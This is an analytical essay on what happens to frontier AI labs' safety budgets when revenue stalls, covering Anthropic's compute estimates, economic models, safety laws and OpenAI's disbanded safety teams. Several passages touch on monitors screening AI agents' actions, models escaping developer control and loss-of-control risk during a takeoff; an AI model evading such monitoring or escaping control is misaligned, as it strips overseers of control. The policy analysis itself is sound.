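# What happens to safety budgets at frontier AI labs when revenue stops growing

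## What a safety budget is, how large it is, and how growth can stop

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the strongest general-purpose AI models. They also pay for most of the safety research on these models. Their money comes from customers, investors or a parent company, and at OpenAI and Anthropic it has grown very quickly. It is unclear whether the safety work would survive an end to that growth. The question became a practical one in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

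No frontier lab has yet paused while its revenue was flat, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from safety teams that a lab dissolved in good years, pauses of a few weeks, published accounts, and industries that ran short of money. Interpreting these cases requires some vocabulary and a rough idea of how much money is at stake.

### What goes into a safety budget

A lab's safety budget is the staff, computing power and outside contracts it devotes to making its models safe, whatever the team is called. Computing power, or compute, means the chips and computing time a lab needs to train, study and run its models. Outside contracts pay for work such as testing by independent organisations. Anthropic, for example, plans to place third-party evaluators from several organisations inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

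A lab can cut each of these separately, and some cuts are easier to see from outside than others. Layoffs make the news, but a manager can move chips from one project to another without leaving a public trace, and a contract can simply lapse.

How a lab divides its safety budget also matters. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Safeguards work is safety work tied to a product on sale, such as misuse filters, monitoring and pre-release testing. Security, which protects a lab's systems and models from theft and intrusion, is related to both and easy to group with them. A lab needs misuse filters for as long as it sells a model, but no customer is waiting for alignment research on models that don't exist yet. So a lab could truthfully report a steady safety budget while the alignment part of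 it halved.

Some safety spending also rises and falls with the amount of work a lab does. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor screens every action before an agent takes it. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions. If Anthropic stopped training stronger models, many of those agents would have less to do, and the monitoring bill would drop even if no one had decided to care less about safety. A fall in total safety spending is therefore weak evidence of a cut unless we know which part of the spending fell.

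### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Labs rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) says this work includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

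The counting rules lower the figure. Soni reports that work advancing safety and capability equally was counted as capability. The estimate also excludes a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, the programs that screen traffic for misuse, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Because classifiers are a central part of safeguards work, the 6% is closer to a measure of alignment research and evaluation than of the whole safety budget. The base is research compute, so it also excludes the chips that answer customers' queries.

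Outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Infobae, 凤凰网 and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all describe it as the safety share of the research that AI agents carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead presents it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not be a measure of safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merges the two figures into a range, 6 to 12% of computing resources for "safety monitoring". The first reading, shared by four outlets in three languages, is probably right. It is at least arithmetically possible, provided that agents account for no more than about half of the research compute, since otherwise their safety work alone would exceed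 6% of the total. The 12% still deserves less weight than the 6%, which those four outlets and EconoTimes all report as the overall safety share.

The 6% figure covers one week at Anthropic, and the company did the classification itself. A big training run that starts or finishes in the sample week could change the share considerably even if safety work stayed the same. Anthropic treats these metrics as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. In 2023, OpenAI promised a single alignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, whereas Anthropic's 6% measures compute actually used.

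The larger problem is that compute is a poor measure of safety work. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, and that some of it depends more on people. *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Still, $18,000 is a trivial amount for a frontier lab. A lab could therefore do a lot of alignment research with a small share of its compute,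 and giving safety a larger share wouldn't guarantee any particular amount of research.

One reason to publish the figure is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Anthropic argued, and so a possible lever in any coordinated slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The options the company discussed included reserving a portion of compute for safety, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if the labs do coordinate, so the share measured during a race is a poor forecast of the share during a pause.

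### Counting people and papers

Headcount would be the natural complement, because so much of this work depends on people, but the counts in circulation come from outsiders. Olson (2026) made what she calls a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she estimated that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

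That leaves about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart that The Information updated in May 2026, puts Anthropic's total staff at around 3,000. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would make up under 6% of the company. Either the lab with the strongest reputation for safety has a strikingly small share of its staff working on it, or Olson's definition is narrow.

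These numbers depend heavily on definitions. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the equivalent of 620 full-time technical safety researchers in the whole field, including 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Olson's figure for OpenAI is more than thirteen times as high. Some of the difference may come from hiring in the months between the two counts. Most of it surely comes from who is counted, since a count of technical alignment researchers leaves out most of the people who build misuse filters or write policies. Neither count separates alignment research from safeguards, which would be the most useful breakdown to compare before and after a stall.

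Publications are easier to count. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog (2016 to 2025), 86 on Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash, to assign each title a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the chance that a publication concerns safety changed over time.

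Anthropic's share fell, a trend Finke calls very robust. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The three companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, as Finke concedes in the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, and readers who commented there found worse problems. His program read Anthropic's main research page but missed the separate blog where the company posts much of its alignment work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which inflates its non-safety total. Most importantly, frontier labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the total used to calculate safety's share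 leaves out most of what it should include. One commenter doubted that any public data could answer the question.

All of these shares, whether of compute, staff or papers, can also mislead. A company that doubles its safety team while tripling in size cuts safety's share of staff by a third. In a stall, a lab that lays off half its sales force and leaves the safety team alone raises safety's share without adding anyone to the team. Absolute amounts therefore matter more than shares for understanding what happens when growth stops, but most of the available figures are shares.

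### Who pays

Labs differ in where the money comes from, and the source decides what a stall would hit first.

- A **product-funded lab** meets its costs mainly by selling its own models.
- An **investor-funded lab** meets them mainly by raising new capital.
- A **parent-funded lab** sits inside a larger company whose other businesses pay for it. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, is the obvious example.

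Real labs draw on a mix of these funding sources. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes the fast growth of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to rising revenue and funding together, and the two are hard to separate because investors pay for the prospect of future sales. The mix affects how a lab's funding can fall. Revenue from existing customers tends to decline gradually, whereas a funding round can fail to close at all. A parent company can support a loss-making lab for years, but it can also withdraw that support for reasons unrelated to AI.

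### Three ways for growth to stop

In a **single-lab pause**, one lab stops training stronger models while its rivals continue. It saves some of the cost of training but loses customers to those rivals. How fast it loses them depends on how fast the rest of the field moves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task models can complete reliably has doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, after a year's pause, rivals' models would handle tasks eight times as long as when the pause began. Revenue would fall by far less than a factor of eight, because many customers don't need the longest tasks. But the pressure on the budget would grow each month, and the safety team would compete for money with whatever the lab thought might win customers back.

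In a **shared pause**, all frontier labs stop training stronger models, by agreement or by law, but go on selling the ones they have. Growth may slow without new models to sell, but the labs also lose their largest reason to spend, and no customer can leave for a better model because nobody has one. At least on paper, this is the least harmful of the three cases for a safety budget. Advocates of a pause usually have this version in mind. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as favouring an option to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up. The case for such a pause thus depends on alignment research continuing at full strength while the labs forgo their next products, but an agreement covering only training would let each company decide whether to keep paying for that research.

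*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Once a lab crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Spreading those benefits is ordinary commerce, so a lab could comply in full by using all its freed chips to serve customers, with nothing extra for alignment.

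In a **market stall**, labs remain free to train stronger models, but sales or new investment stop growing. This is the harshest case because each lab still fears that a rival will pull ahead, and keeping up costs as much as before or more. Labs no longer get the extra money each year that let them expand everything at once, so a lab that wants a bigger safety team has to cut something else.

A stall in the market can happen without a stall in the technology, and vice versa. Anthropic describes a future in which AI progress levels off while today's models spread through the economy. It considers that unlikely, but says it would expect major changes in the world even if capabilities were frozen. Sales could then rise for years. Models can also improve quickly while investors lose patience. Anthropic also mentions a supply shock, such as a sudden shortage of chips or electricity, which would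 slow progress and make the labs' own investment more expensive. That would affect a safety budget much as a market stall would, even if demand stayed strong.

### What a pause could free

Pausing only the training run that produces a new model would free less compute than one might think. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of these final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies.

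| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents for their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong. For the final runs, Denain and Wu converted estimates of the number of calculations used to train each released model into dollars, using assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The results are very uncertain. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is especially uncertain. The OpenAI figure is also an estimate, and it describes a year that is now fairly distant. The finding that final runs take only a minority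 of the spending at three such different companies is more reliable.

The rest of the money goes on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that never reach the public. The amount of compute a pause would free therefore depends heavily on its wording, whereas a market stall would free none. Suppose a lab gives 6% of its research compute to safety, as Anthropic estimated for itself, and 10% to final runs, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024. (These figures come from different companies and years and use different units, so the example shows only orders of magnitude.) A ban on final runs alone would free enough compute to raise safety's share from 6% to 16%. If the ban also stopped half of the other research, it would free a further 42% of the total, seven times the current safety share.

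Extra chips would help safety research only as far as there are people, or AI agents, to use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works with a model of AI research by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI agents. In that model, doubling compute with the same labour yields about 37% more progress. Halving the labour while doubling the compute yields about 7% less than before. If safety research behaved the same way, a lab could dismiss half its safety staff in a pause, hand the remainder twice the chips and lose very little. That should make one suspicious of the model as applied here. It describes progress in AI software, where running experiments is most of the job, and nobody has shown that the exponents carry over to alignment, where a good deal of the work is deciding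 what to test. The calculation does suggest that compute could cushion a cut in staff, and that a lab's management might find this argument convenient.

Pausing can also free chips without freeing much money. Labs sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity in later years, often whether or not they use it. A lab bound by such contracts saves little cash by pausing. It can use the idle chips for safety research at almost no extra cost, but salaries are as hard to pay as before.

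## Why companies pay for safety work, and which reasons survive a stall

A lab that pauses may have idle chips and salaries it struggles to pay. Whether it keeps its safety staff will depend on why it hired them. Companies have roughly five reasons to pay for safety work: customers may pay more for safer models, the work can clear the next model for release, the law requires some of it, it helps to attract staff, and the company's leaders may believe in it. In a growing company these reasons mostly support the same decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell which one explains a safety budget. A stall affects each reason differently.

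### Customers who pay for safer models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out the commercial motive as a game between one provider of an AI model and several competing firms that build it into their products. The firms might be travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, and the provider suffers no direct loss. The provider invests in safety only because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. The game has four steps:

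1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for consumers by choosing how much to produce.

Both sides invest by collecting training data. A firm's cost per unit of output is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data (n = 1 means it adds none) and k is the firm's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it fits the firm's task less well. β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates, b is the avoidable cost of accidents, and a covers everything that more data can't reduce.

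Each firm tops up the provider's work until it reaches a target, k_m:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), with k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is what a data point costs the firm, and A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its unit costs rise. A is proportional to the size of the market, since a firm with more sales loses more from the same defect.

The access fee passes some of this value back. Bargaining splits the firm's gain from using the model, and the provider gets a fraction φ of it from each of m firms. If the fee is a flat subscription and a data point costs the provider λ_p, its most profitable level of safety data is

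n* = max(1, min(n_s, n_b))

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

The first expression, n_s, applies while firms still add safety data of their own. Extra data from the provider then saves them the expense of collecting it, so its value depends on the price of data and not on the size of the market. n_b applies once the provider supplies so much data that firms add none. Extra data then prevents accidents, which cost more as sales rise.

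A made-up example with ten firms shows the difference. It assumes φ = ½, ρ = ½ and β = 1. Data costs the firms four times what it costs the provider (λ = 4, λ_p = 1), and bA is 1,600 at the starting level of sales.

| Sales (start = 100) | Provider's safety data, n | Data each firm adds, k | Combined protection, k + √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
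| 12.5 | 63 | 0 | 7.9 |

Sales can fall by three quarters before the provider cuts its safety investment. The firms cut theirs first, so total protection declines from the start. If the provider had already been doing all the safety work, as in the third row, any further loss of sales would have reduced its investment.

These formulas describe a game played only once, so they depend on the level of sales and not on growth. Sales of 100 justify the same investment whether last year's sales were 50 or 100, and a stall in which revenue merely stops rising would not weaken this motive. Growth does matter if safety training pays off over several years. Suppose it pays off over three. If the provider expects sales to double each year, the investment serves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 times the first year's sales, but if it expects flat sales, only 3 times. In the formulas, this is equivalent to a 57% fall in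 the size of the market. A provider in the first row would still invest 100, while its customers would cut their own additions from 10 to about 3. A provider in the third row would cut its investment from 100 to about 57. So expected growth matters for safety work with a long payoff and hardly at all for work that pays off at once, such as a filter against this month's attacks.

Competition among the downstream firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer travel agency takes customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total. But competition also reduces profits, and Tsoy finds that adding more firms lowers the level of safety each firm aims for. The provider may invest too little, because it captures only part of the value it creates. The firms would collectively be willing to pay it to invest more, but they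 can't do so because each negotiates its fee with the provider separately.

One extension of the game is relevant to price wars, which are likely in a stall. If firms can switch to a rival provider or a freely downloadable model, the provider's fees fall, but its best level of safety investment stays the same as long as it can still make a profit, because it can still charge extra for a safer model. This assumes that a company can always find the money for a profitable investment. A lab short of cash may not, and evidence from other industries suggests that pressure on earnings affects safety.

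The game's assumptions limit how far its result applies to frontier labs. The firms are identical to keep the formulas readable, though the provider behaves similarly when Tsoy gives them different costs. AI improves their products only modestly and drives none of them out of business. Most importantly, the harms are everyday ones, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, which diminish predictably with more data. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The result therefore applies to safeguards work and gives no reason to expect customers to pay for alignment research on future models.

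Within that range, a shared pause weakens this motive only slightly, because sales hold up. With no better model to sell, labs might even compete on reliability. A single-lab pause weakens the motive more, because customers leave and the lab moves down the rows of the table.

### Findings that rivals can use

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier AI companies do too little safety research because it has large up-front fixed costs and much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models costs $40 million to develop and would be worth $15 million to each of four labs. It is worth developing, because its total value to the four is $60 million. But if one lab pays for it and the others can simply read the paper, the lab that pays loses $25 million, so each lab does better by waiting for another to develop it.

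A lot of safety work, however, is specific to a product. A misuse filter tuned on one company's traffic, or a pre-release test of one model, is of limited use to another company, so the lab that pays for such work gets most of the benefit. Trout's own analysis partly supports this. Trout finds much less evidence of distorted incentives for accidents involving a company's product, and for frequent small accidents, than for catastrophes that hit outsiders.

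The reply works for safeguards but mostly doesn't refute the argument about alignment research. One exception is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It grew partly out of alignment research and made chatbots far more useful, so it was surely a good investment. But rivals adopted it too, and a finance director can't budget on the hope that the next alignment result will also become a product.

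Slower growth makes the up-front cost harder to justify, because the lab has fewer future sales over which to recover it. A market stall is therefore bad for research whose benefits spill over to other labs, even if it barely affects filters and monitoring. In a shared pause, labs can still free-ride on each other, though they have less reason to fear that a published result will speed up a rival's next model. If only one lab pauses, its findings mainly help competitors who are still training. That is a poor use of money commercially, but a lab that paused because it feared what those competitors might build should want them to have the findings.

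### Clearing the next model for release

Unfinished safety work can also keep a finished model from customers. Anthropic says in the registration statement for its share sale that it has released some models late, or restricted access to them at first, to give its safety measures time to catch up (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A team that can shorten such a delay is worth a good part of what the model would earn in the meantime.

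The need to release the next model is probably the strongest motive for safety spending when sales stall. A lab with flat sales badly wants that model on the market and will pay for whatever testing it needs to release it. The lab has less reason to pay for anything beyond that, and evaluators face more pressure to find the model acceptable.

During a pause, a lab has no release to prepare for and loses much of its motive to pay for safety work, unless the pause has a condition attached. If the lab has promised to resume only once it can show that its safeguards work, it needs its safety team to get back to normal business. The same is true of a shared pause that ends when labs produce evidence of safety. If a shared pause ends on a fixed date, labs have a reason to put off safety work until the last few months.

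### What the law requires

Legal duties set a floor under safety spending that doesn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm. These are the main duties for developers of frontier models in three jurisdictions:

| Law | Applies from | Main safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models, including with adversarial tests; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft and intrusion |
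| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents; send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Nearly everything on this list is testing, security or paperwork, and none of these laws requires a company to do alignment research. California comes closest, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, and large developers have to explain how they assess and manage that risk. But they can do so by describing the tests and monitoring they already have. The European duty to mitigate systemic risks might require new research where no known method works, but restricting a model's use would usually be a cheaper way to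 comply.

Much of the safety work required by law is tied to new models, so any pause in new models reduces it, though incident reporting and the assessment of models in internal use continue. A market stall does not remove the legal duties, except perhaps for small labs, because California applies its fuller requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above that threshold, but an investor-funded lab with nothing on sale could be below it.

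The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 adds promises to these duties. Six AI and chip companies committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, and to having internal teams, outside auditors and a board committee check the controls. The accord sets aside no compute for safety research, as Gan points out.

Liability for accidents is a less direct legal incentive, and it may weaken when money runs short. A company that couldn't pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call judgment-proofness. Trout judged that a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt the smaller AI start-ups, while Anthropic and OpenAI might survive it by raising more capital. Both companies have grown enormously since then. But raising capital becomes difficult in a market stall, so the threat of being sued may weaken at the same time as the other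 incentives.

### Staff and leaders who care about safety

Frontier labs compete hard for researchers, many of whom worry about what they are building. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reports that these workers asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. A company could lose some of these people if it visibly neglects safety. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so we can't infer from the number of signatures how many would resign over a cut to the safety team or take lower pay to work somewhere more careful.

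Employees can put pressure on a lab when they act together. Trout notes that California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, which makes leaving easy, and cites the more than 700 OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in 2023. They were demanding the return of Sam Altman, the dismissed chief executive, so the episode is evidence that employees have power, but not that they would use it for safety.

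That power depends on staff being able to find jobs elsewhere. In a single-lab pause, rivals are still hiring, so the paused lab will probably lose people who want to train frontier models and keep, or even attract, those who approve of the pause. A shared pause reduces demand for capability researchers everywhere but leaves safety researchers employable, at least if governments or the agreement create work for them. In a market stall, competing offers become scarce and shares lose value, so management has less to fear from unhappy staff.

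Leaders' belief in safety work is the motive that depends least on sales. Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and acknowledges that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. Gan infers that it holds back compute it could sell so that it can use the chips for research. Its leaders therefore appear to value research more than the revenue they give up. But this is mostly frontier research, which also keeps the company ahead of its rivals, so the choice does not prove that they would put alignment research first in a bad year.

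Leaders who pause their lab alone presumably do so out of conviction, and would probably defend the safety team at first. A shared pause imposed by law is no evidence of what the leaders believe. The market stall is the difficult case, because someone who thinks the world is safer with their own lab at the frontier can sincerely conclude that the lab must survive first, and that alignment research whose benefits are years away can wait. Leaders also change. Anthropic's charter and trust exist partly to protect its mission from that kind of pressure, but they don't provide the money for salaries.

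### Reserving a share of compute

Alignment research thus depends heavily on conviction, with some help from staff and from conditions on releases. A legal minimum would make this support less fragile. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after employees published the Pacing the Frontier open letter, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Labs would keep the customer revenue they need to pay salaries.

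A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and companies would have a strong incentive to present capability work as safety work. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of work done with the reserved compute, with limited exceptions and outside auditors to check. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The same spillover would leave companies with little commercial reason to do the safety research well, since they would be giving that away too.

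The proposed safety share would start at about 5% and rise once the system was working. Starting that low would do no great harm if companies wasted the share on capabilities. Even 5% may be more than a lab spends on safety now. Anthropic's 6% was a share of its research compute only. If research took about 70% of all its compute, the safety share of the total would be roughly 4%.

The same proposal includes a simpler option, a temporary pause in which companies could use their compute only to serve customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Taken literally, this would forbid compute-heavy safety research during the pause. The AI Futures Project would like to add a safety minimum, but admits that this is more complicated. The wording matters to anyone who wants a pause to give alignment research time to catch up.

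### Taking compute from customers or from research

Gan responds to these proposals by asking where the extra safety compute should come from. In the model, one lab divides its compute between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The lab is going through what forecasters call a takeoff, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A regulator wants to minimise the chance of losing control of AI along the way. It can't take away more than 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the takeoff, or delay any milestone by more than a year.

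Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). With a safety share of s per cent, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5))

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so almost tripling the share to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

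Taking compute for safety work from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't change the pace of the takeoff. Taking it from capability research slows the takeoff, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of compute taken from research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. It can also hurt customers more, because it delays both better models and the point when chips are no longer needed for research.

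Taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of danger per unit of service lost. The figure for taking it from research depends on what happens to the freed chips at the end. It is 0.062 if customers can use all of them at once and 0.111 if they can use none. The two options are equal if customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute. Below that share, slowing research removes more danger for the same loss of service.

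Under other assumptions, a lab can lose less by taking safety compute from research than from customers. If research already takes more than about 64% of compute, this is true regardless of how much customers can use. Taking compute from research also becomes more attractive when customers have already given up a lot, since each further cut hurts them more. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that a lab in this position should take extra safety compute from capability work. The 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could still be below 64%.

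In the main result, safety compute taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting estimate. The lab achieves this by giving safety more than a third of its compute at the beginning and a smaller share later, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Spreading the same sacrifice evenly over time lowers the 75% only to about 58%.

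These percentages follow from the model's inputs and are not measurements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers as an illustration. The project also supposes that good regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that more safety compute also helps. Gan also assumes in the main version that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

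The model is even less informative about money. Its lab has no profits to protect or wages to pay, and its stock of chips doubles every six months regardless of sales, so the compute in a constant 5% share for safety doubles too. In a stall, that 5% might stay the same size or shrink, and a legal minimum written as a percentage would shrink with it.

Still, the customers Gan describes lose services only when the lab takes away compute they were using. If demand falls short during a market stall and a lab has idle chips under contracts it must honour, it can give them to safety research without taking anything from customers or capability research. A rule reserving 70% of compute for customers would hinder this unless it exempted capacity that nobody wanted to buy.

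## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: safety teams dissolved while revenue grew

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It voluntarily pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. The team lasted less than a year. By August 2026, OpenAI had also closed two smaller teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI, put its safety staff under a research executive, and either reorganised or disbanded a fourth team (accounts differ). Sales grew quickly throughout, which makes OpenAI a good test of whether growth alone can protect a safety budget.

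### The 20 per cent pledge

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received close to the promised 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for "flex" compute to start new projects between these reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

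One of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 to 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The last reading is strained, but it would make the New Yorker's figure compatible with the promise for as long as the team existed.

OpenAI also promised a share of only the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount was fixed while its total compute kept growing. Suppose it had 100 units of compute a year at the time and doubled its capacity annually. On the generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year, which is 20% of the total in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. On the less generous reading, it would get 5 units a year, and its share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while the team's share shrank. If total compute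 stopped growing, the team's share would stop falling.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. I'd guess both accounts are partly right, and both are worrying, because a safety budget that depends on one executive's standing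 is fragile in any market. If a lab allocates compute quarterly and its sales stall, it could take away most of a safety team's compute within three months without announcing it.

### Reassignments and resignations in 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described this as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

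Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism by setting out their approach to safety. According to Kahn, they put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. This in effect moves effort from alignment research to safeguards work, even if total safety spending stays the same.

People kept leaving anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were still there in August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the departures as people "individually giving up" and said that some of those who stayed were doing similar work on other teams. This is one critic's estimate, it covers only AGI safety researchers, and it doesn't include how many replacements OpenAI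 hired. But if a company leaves such vacancies open, the team shrinks just as it would through layoffs.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI, closed in October 2024. Its leader, Miles Brundage, said when he announced his departure that OpenAI was disbanding the team and absorbing it into others, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Policy advice requires salaries but very few chips, so a shortage of compute can't explain the closure.

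### Mission Alignment and the merger with research

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had disbanded it in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, so its closure is weak evidence about research on controlling models, although Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* treats the team as a probable successor to Superalignment. Seven salaries also could not have mattered much to a company of OpenAI's size.

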